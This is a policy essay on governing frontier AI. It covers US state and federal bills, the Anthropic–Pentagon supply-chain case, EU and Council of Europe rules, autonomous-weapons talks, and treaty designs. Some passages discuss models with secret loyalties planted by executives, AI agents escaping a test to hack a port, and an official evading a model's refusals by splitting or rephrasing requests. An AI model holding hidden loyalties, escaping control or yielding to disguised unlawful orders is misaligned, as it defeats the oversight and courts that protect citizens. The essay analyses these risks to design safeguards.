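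Privacy groups want federal law to start from the strongest state rules. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the panel that Congress should identify those rules and match them. EPIC has also fought attempts to override state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

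At least for now, it seems better for federal AI law to set minimum requirements that states can add to than to bar states from going further. States can respond to a new danger in months, and frontier AI changes too fast for Congress to be the only source of new rules. The industry's argument for limiting state rules would be stronger if Congress had a record of updating its technology laws quickly.

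### After the November elections

The elections made a federal law that overrides stricter state rules less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even the previous Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

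But a Democratic bill needs the signature of President Trump, whose administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need votes from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The current Congress also ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. Crowell & Moring, which mentions both proposals in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

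At the December panel, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler didn't expect the president to sign one by then. Schruers expected some movement but wasn't sure how much. The states are likely to act first. In Utah, Fiefia will reintroduce his bill on safety plans and incident reports. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

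### Which kinds of misuse do these duties reach?

These laws work best against outsiders who try to use a model to cause a disaster. If a customer asks for help with a nerve agent, the developer should already have tested how much its model can help, decided what to block and published its approach. Security rules also make it harder to steal the model's weights and remove the safeguards.

These rules work much less well when the developer misuses its own model. Suppose a chief executive has his company's best model break into a competitor's network. Under SB 53, a cyberattack contributes to catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the chief executive is overseeing it. The damage would also have to exceed $1 billion or hurt more than 50 people. The attack would be a crime under ordinary hacking laws, but SB 53 would probably not require the company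 to plan for it or report it. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat broader, because it also covers help with cyber weapons that isn't publicly available.

A company that used a model to lobby every member of a legislature, or to slip political advice into its assistant's answers, would be even further from the American definition, because neither use kills people or destroys property. European law fits political misuse better. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society, and the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies should assess. But the EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company.

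A secret loyalty would be hard to catch under any of these laws. SB 53 requires companies to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including by insiders. This could expose a rogue engineer, but it does little about a chief executive who can authorise the change himself. An auditor who checks the company against its own framework has no reason to look for secret loyalties if the framework doesn't mention them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could do more, since they would see unredacted records and models in internal use. But they would be looking for catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to add a duty to test for secret loyalties.

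The laws also place few limits on governments. California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. The EU excludes national security. China's measures protect the state from what people might do with AI but offer people little protection from the state. A surveillance platform like Mali's affects millions of people, but it would not count as a catastrophe in California because the harm builds up through separate arrests.

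SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public knows it exists.

The law also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal way to report, and if a report accuses a director or officer, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a hidden loyalty would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The June draft of the federal bill included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's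 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors' summary of the July version lists none.

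## What limits what governments may do with AI?

Fines and audits for AI companies depend on a government willing to impose them. When a government misuses AI, its prosecutors, inspectors and police work for the people they would have to stop. The usual remedy is to divide power, so that a court, a legislature or another country can block the officials who use the AI. The company that supplies the AI can also refuse, as one did in 2026.

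### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's model Claude reached the American armed forces largely through Palantir, a data-analysis company. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

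The Pentagon ended a contract for Claude worth an estimated $200 million, and it could have stopped there. But on 3 March Hegseth also formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", a designation that lets the government forbid its contractors, as well as its own staff, to use a product. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

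OpenAI had already signed its own contract by then, hours before the United States went to war with Iran. Sam Altman said the contract respected both principles Anthropic had insisted on. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, so the contract's limits depend heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

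| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | March: the judge suspends most of the government's measures | April: the judges leave the designation in place while they hear the case |
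| Main ruling | 27 August: the judge blocks the designation permanently | 25 September: the judges uphold the designation, two to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon seemed to be punishing Anthropic for airing the dispute in public, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In her August decision, she called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

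The Washington judges saw the same events as a dispute over a contract term. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they held that the 2018 act is broader than the statute in Lin's case and covers a supplier with no hostile intent. They didn't reject her reading of that statute. They also held that the Pentagon had skipped a procedure the act requires before a designation, but that the error was harmless.

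The evidence of risk was fairly thin. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. They also relied on two incidents described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the act required malicious intent.

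Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta backed the request. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, as did the government on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the designation under the 2018 act stands. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

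National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) against any American company whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers choose which lawful operations their products will support. Voters can't remove the chief executive of Anthropic the way they can remove a president. If every supplier had that choice, a commander would have to read a dozen sets of terms before acting, and a company head with political aims of his own could cripple operations he disliked. The second risk should also concern people who worry about executives using AI to gain power.

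Anthropic's best reply is that what counts as "lawful" depends on laws written before AI made some things easier. American agencies can often buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could always combine such records to follow one person, but AI might make it possible to follow millions. Each purchase could be lawful even though Congress never voted for tracking on that scale. Amodei's objection on weapons was mostly that current models made too many mistakes to pick human targets by themselves.

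Elected governments should have the last word on how their armies use AI. But allowing "any lawful use" doesn't give voters a say over uses their representatives have never considered. Congress could settle the surveillance question by requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying personal data in bulk. That rule would bind every agency and supplier.

Without such a law, a supplier's refusal is a weak check. The Pentagon found a replacement almost immediately, and suppliers often can't see what their customers do. Amodei told an interviewer in June that Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had played any part in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that such a use wouldn't have crossed either of the company's lines. The designation weakens the check further, because a company that refuses now risks losing its sales to other defence contractors as well as its own contract.

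### Europe's bans and their exceptions

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI by both public bodies and companies. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists the main ones: manipulating people's behaviour, social scoring, predictive policing, reading emotions in workplaces and schools, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Some of the bans are narrower than this list suggests. For example, the Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act also bans using biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's political opinions.

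Police may still use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child, to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority first, or within 24 hours in an emergency. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether and how far fines apply to public bodies, so a government can largely exempt itself from them.

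The Act leaves out AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a ministry or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act does apply to detectives who borrow an intelligence service's facial recognition system to look for a burglar. But a minister who wants to track opposition leaders at a rally has a reason to give the job to the intelligence service and call it national security. Human rights law still applies there, but the opposition leaders could do little about the tracking unless they found out about it.

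The Council of Europe, a body of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a treaty aimed more directly at governments. Its convention on AI requires parties to make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It treats the armed forces and the security services differently:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
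- A state doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

On paper, a government that spied on its opponents to win an election would violate that understanding. However, the convention creates no court to rule on violations, only a conference of the parties that would interpret the text and follow how states carry it out.

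The treaty also isn't in force. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign when it opened in September 2024, but it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Two years later only the EU had ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU isn't a Council member, so its ratification doesn't count toward those three. The treaty takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more states had ratified by the end of September 2026, it could not have taken effect before January 2027.

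Governments that have signed the treaty but not ratified it must still avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. They can also tell voters that they support the first binding treaty on AI without yet having to change any domestic law. This may partly explain why ratification has been slow, though some of the delay is probably ordinary parliamentary business.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. American policy doesn't ban such weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. For example, a commander could send a drone to search a particular valley for two hours and attack any enemy radars it finds,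 and his choice of place, time and type of target might count as sufficient judgment.

The rest of the directive concerns reliability and approval. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems are exempt from these reviews, such as one that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship while the crew supervises it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

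These requirements are sensible, and they show why the Pentagon and Anthropic could both claim to support human control. But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and the secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, so it restrains the secretary much less than it restrains military officers.

A treaty would be harder to rewrite. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, met in Geneva for their five-yearly conference. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked them to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. At least 50 states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, and the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, as WGCU's *U.N. talks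 seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The talks ended in a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had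 agreed to just talk "for the 14th year".

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, and its members agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995. When they couldn't agree to ban landmines, the countries that wanted a ban negotiated a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention. Countries could do the same for autonomous weapons, but the states that build the most advanced ones would probably not join. The United States never ratified the Ottawa Convention, though over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile.

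The weapons convention covers armed conflict, including civil war, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless states gave a new protocol a wider scope, even a strong one might not apply to a president who sent armed robots against a crowd in his own capital.

### Testing three proposals on one order

The Forethought report on coups proposes rules for how officials use AI, which would apply before any robots were deployed in public. Its proposals include AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, several independent suppliers, and records that legislatures and courts can inspect.

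Suppose a president's adviser tells the domestic intelligence agency to have its AI write a daily file on forty opposition politicians, covering whom they meet, who funds them and what they plan to say. He has no warrant and says he is looking for foreign agents.

A system that refuses unlawful orders should turn the adviser down if he describes the job honestly, but he has good reason to disguise it. He can ask for the politicians' public diaries and for phone locations near their offices in separate requests, then have an assistant combine the two. Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest in China, but complied when the user rephrased the request. A more robust system would check a court's register for a matching warrant before opening a file on any named citizen, rather than rely on the model's assessment of the adviser's story. A determined adviser could still evade the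 check by describing the politicians as map coordinates or phone numbers, but he would have to work much harder.

Mistaken refusals matter less for domestic agencies than in battle. If the system wrongly blocks a genuine search for a spy, the agency loses perhaps a day while a judge reviews the request, whereas a soldier under fire may not have a minute. It would therefore be reasonable to require strict refusals first in the systems that domestic agencies use. But in the September ruling, the judges counted Claude's refusal to answer questions as evidence of a risk, even though a supplier that refuses only unlawful orders should be safe under a contract for "any lawful use". Suppliers will be reluctant to build in refusals unless Congress requires them or protects the companies that do.

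Having several suppliers could actually make the adviser's job easier. Say the agency has systems from three companies, and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing his order. He needs only one to comply, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

With a single supplier, the chance of failure would be 30%. If a second company's system has to approve what the first one does, both must fail, and the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. These numbers are invented, and real models may fail together because their makers train them in similar ways. Still, the agency would need a rule requiring this approval as well as more suppliers. A mix of suppliers is more useful against a secret loyalty, because a company head who had corrupted his own model would still face systems he didn't control.

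Keeping records would probably do the most to stop the adviser. The system would log every request, with the name of the person who made it and the legal basis he gave, and send a copy to a court that the agency doesn't control. A judge who saw forty opposition names and no warrants wouldn't need to understand AI to see what was happening. The legislature should have access too, and the law should guarantee it to members of the minority party, since a committee controlled by the president's allies may prefer not to look. Only a few judges and legislators could read the logs in full, because foreign spies would want to know whom the agency is watching.

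The agency could avoid the log by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Mali's surveillance platform does. A law on records would therefore have to forbid officials from using unlogged systems for this work and protect employees who report them. Even then, the law would act too late to stop some abuses. The harm from the adviser's files builds over months, which gives a court time to act, but armed robots could arrest the politicians in one night. The robots would have to be designed in advance to refuse such an order.

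## What could states agree with one another?

A country that strictly limits its own army's robots will worry about a rival whose army has no such limits. Its laws don't apply to that rival, but an agreement between the two governments might. Such agreements range from a non-binding joint statement to a treaty that bans a technology and provides for inspections.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who checks | How a state leaves |
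|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Nobody in law, though leaders put their reputations behind it | Nobody in particular | It ignores the declaration |
| Incident channel | The governments at each end | Each side sees only whether the other calls and answers | It stops answering |
| Common testing standards | Developers, once governments write the standards into their own laws | National testing institutes or auditors | It changes its own law |
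| International agency | Member states, as far as the agency's founding treaty goes | The agency's staff | It gives notice |
| Treaty that limits or bans development | Member states, which must then bind their developers and armies | Inspectors, and other members' intelligence services | It gives notice, often of three to twelve months, if the treaty allows it |

### Declarations and the Call for Control

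In November 2023, 28 governments and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and warned of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse of AI and loss of control over it, as Computer Weekly reported. The United States and China both signed. Six months later in Seoul, 27 governments and the EU agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories.

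A newer declaration asks for more. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on 21 September, has three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
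- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The 22 original signatories include the presidents or prime ministers of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The president of the European Commission and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. The United States, China and India didn't sign (The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*).

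The wording commits governments to little. The signatories want testing to be "mandatory", but they address that demand to companies and don't promise to pass the necessary laws. They ask UN members only to "explore" an institution, which would respond to a dangerous model by calling a meeting. The text asks for AI use that respects international law, but none of its three demands covers governments' own use of AI. One signatory is the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, a country whose officials, according to Anthropic, used Claude in an influence operation.

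Declarations can turn into firmer rules, but slowly. A UN group of experts on cyberattacks first met in 2004 and produced eleven norms in 2015, such as not attacking critical infrastructure, but these are still voluntary. The column in The Indian Express concludes that consensus norms require the main adversaries to take part, and that a decade-long process is too slow for AI.

### An incident channel between the United States and China

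The United States and China, the main adversaries, have been talking, though mostly about smaller matters. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

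States could agree to warn one another quickly about AI accidents, much as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. If AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into the computers of a port in Shanghai, Chinese officials might think it was an attack and retaliate. A quick message explaining the accident, with technical details to help the port shut the agents out, could prevent that.

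Before the US government could tell China that an apparent attack was an accident, it would have to know about the accident itself. US state laws give developers days to report most critical incidents, and those reports go to the states. China might also doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would call it an accident too. Chinese officials would also have to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

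It also isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A federal duty to report incidents within hours would probably help the channel more than another summit would.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

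On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

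VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

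Bessent's two versions would lead to very different armies. A drone that hunts enemy radars on its own makes many military decisions, but few people would call its flight a major operation. Pentagon policy already requires some human judgment, so the United States could probably keep the narrower promise without changing anything.

Human involvement can also be minimal. If a machine recommends 300 targets and an officer has an hour to approve them, he has 12 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make.

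The understanding may still have some value, because an officer who objects to an autonomous weapon can now cite his own president. But outsiders have no text they can use to check either army's conduct. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

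Few public steps have followed Shenzhen so far. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two countries' armed forces are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include AI. The presidents are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

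### Common testing standards

If several countries accepted the same safety tests, a developer wouldn't need to repeat them in each one, and a government would find it harder to be lenient with its own companies. Friendly countries already cooperate in this way, but their cooperation depends on what their governments want at the time. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

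Two days later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed standards for the tests themselves. They want developers to keep hacking-capable models on machines with no connection to outside networks, at least at first. An international body would set the containment standards and keep a register of security incidents, which it would eventually publish. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who didn't sign, thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. That view is reasonable and consistent with the proposal, since containment standards are meant to address engineering failures.

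Countries without frontier developers could enforce common standards through their markets. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit only models that have passed agreed tests and audits. They hope for a common plan by the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

A market can be a stronger lever than a fine. Suppose these countries account for a quarter of a developer's sales. Losing them for a year would cost

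0.25 × 365 ≈ 91 days of sales

while the EU's maximum fine for a large developer comes to about 11. But the threat would also hurt the countries that made it, because their hospitals and businesses want the best models. They could turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, whose makers may not care about the tests. Market rules also miss a model that a company or an army never sells.

### An international agency

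The United Nations already has a scientific panel to establish the facts about AI. It created the panel after adopting the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and held its first global dialogue on governing AI in Geneva in July 2026, as El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* reports. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarise research without prescribing policy. They can't inspect laboratories, and their mandate excludes military AI.

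Proposals for an agency with more power differ mainly in how much the agency would do itself. The column in The Indian Express proposes relying mostly on national laws, with shared capability thresholds and compulsory reports of incidents across borders. Only the most capable systems would face inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, compares four designs and favours an organisation of governments that also gives experts and civil society a role. Governments need to be in charge if inspectors are to enter military laboratories, but they are also the members most likely to want a weak agency.

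Some developing countries have feared that they would be the ones under inspection. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, says in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that they asked whether talk of safety was a way to deny them the technology. She sees more agreement on safety now, but says it is very new. Promises of shared benefits could reassure these countries, though *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing such promises over time among the main hurdles to an AI agreement.

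In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control of AI.

### A ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants states to prohibit superintelligence, by which he means autonomous AI vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a country's security forces. He argued in the magazine Persuasion in June that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that research on controlling AI is falling further behind AI's capabilities. He also argued that even if one company solved the problem, another could rush ahead without the solution.

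He thinks states could enforce a ban because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Satellites can spot the data centres. Each member would stop anyone from building superintelligence on its territory and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence against outsiders who tried. Better algorithms and smaller chips could soon make this kind of monitoring impossible, so he wants governments to act quickly, and in September he urged them not to wait for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

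The idea has some political support. American signatories of a 2025 call for prohibition ranged from Susan Rice, a Democratic national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits.

Miotti's nuclear comparison is less encouraging than he suggests. He notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, but nine states now have such weapons, four more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. If one superintelligence could end humanity, a ban that failed four times would be a disaster. Miotti can reply that no government has an interest in building something that would overpower it. That is true only if leaders share his view of the danger, because a leader who believed his own scientists could control superintelligence would still have a reason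 to hurry to build it.

A ban also needs a rule that inspectors can apply before anyone has built what it forbids. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes numerical limits into the treaty and advises against starting with smaller steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a middle course. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would allow useful models, but the institutes would have to agree on which risks are unacceptable.

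### What earlier treaties can teach

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from having them. IAEA inspectors check that those other members comply. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A state could likewise train experts and build data centres while complying with an AI treaty, then leave when it was ready.

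The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. A limit on AI would require the leading states, and some of the world's richest companies, to give something up first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better model for binding companies. It bans toxic chemicals by purpose, so a factory may make phosgene for plastics but not for shells. Each member must apply the ban to its own people and firms through criminal law, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants. By 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, used chemical weapons again after giving up its declared stockpile. A member can leave with 90 days' notice.

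Armies could give up poison gas partly because they had more useful weapons, but they may not have more useful alternatives to AI. A model's purpose is also harder to identify than a shell's. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans armies from using tear gas in war but lets police use it at home. An AI treaty with a similar exception would permit much of the surveillance and repression that worries people most.

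States can start cooperating before the science is settled, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research the damage to the ozone layer but not to reduce that damage. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of the main harmful chemicals, and members later tightened this to a phase-out. Members can tighten existing limits without a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote that binds them all. The protocol also restricts trade with outsiders and pays poorer countries' extra costs, which helped make membership universal. A member can leave after four years, with a year's notice.

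An AI treaty would need a way to change its thresholds quickly, similar to the ozone treaty's. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, while there is no substitute for the most capable AI. Ozone loss was also slow, so waiting two years for binding limits did little harm. Frontier AI has recently improved by about 28 points on Epoch's index over two years.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each gave up a possible military advantage because it feared an arms race, and the limits held for nearly 30 years. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced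 another arms treaty, START II.

When Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he didn't need to show that Russia had cheated, because the treaty let each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events justified leaving. An AI treaty with the same clause would last only as long as every leading state thought it worthwhile. Withdrawal could also leave other states with less time to respond than Russia had. Missile defences take years to build, but a state with data centres already running could start a forbidden training run the day after it left an AI treaty.

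### How would a limit on AI end?

Most proposals for limiting AI focus on how the limit would start, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when it should be relaxed. He imagines NATO members and China capping the compute that anyone may use to train a model, while some weaker states stay outside the agreement. None of the eight treaty regimes he surveys includes a condition for deciding that its purpose has been met. They mostly deal with members who want to leave early.

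A fixed end date for the limit is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last year preparing for it to lapse. If the limit instead ended after a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident, and a quiet period under the limit wouldn't prove that lifting it would be safe. Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope would be the most accurate condition, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress.

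He therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

A member could also leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is that short because members would want to be free to respond before an outsider finished building a data centre large enough to reach the limit, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. Finke wouldn't include any right to withdraw if every state able to build frontier AI had joined.

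A four-month notice period may be short enough for members to respond to an outsider, but it gives them little protection from each other. A country that already has large data centres wouldn't need to build anything before leaving, so the others would have only four months to decide whether to leave as well. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. The Chinese government would have to trust that an American withdrawal wasn't a plan to extend that lead. A longer notice period for members with large data centres might help.

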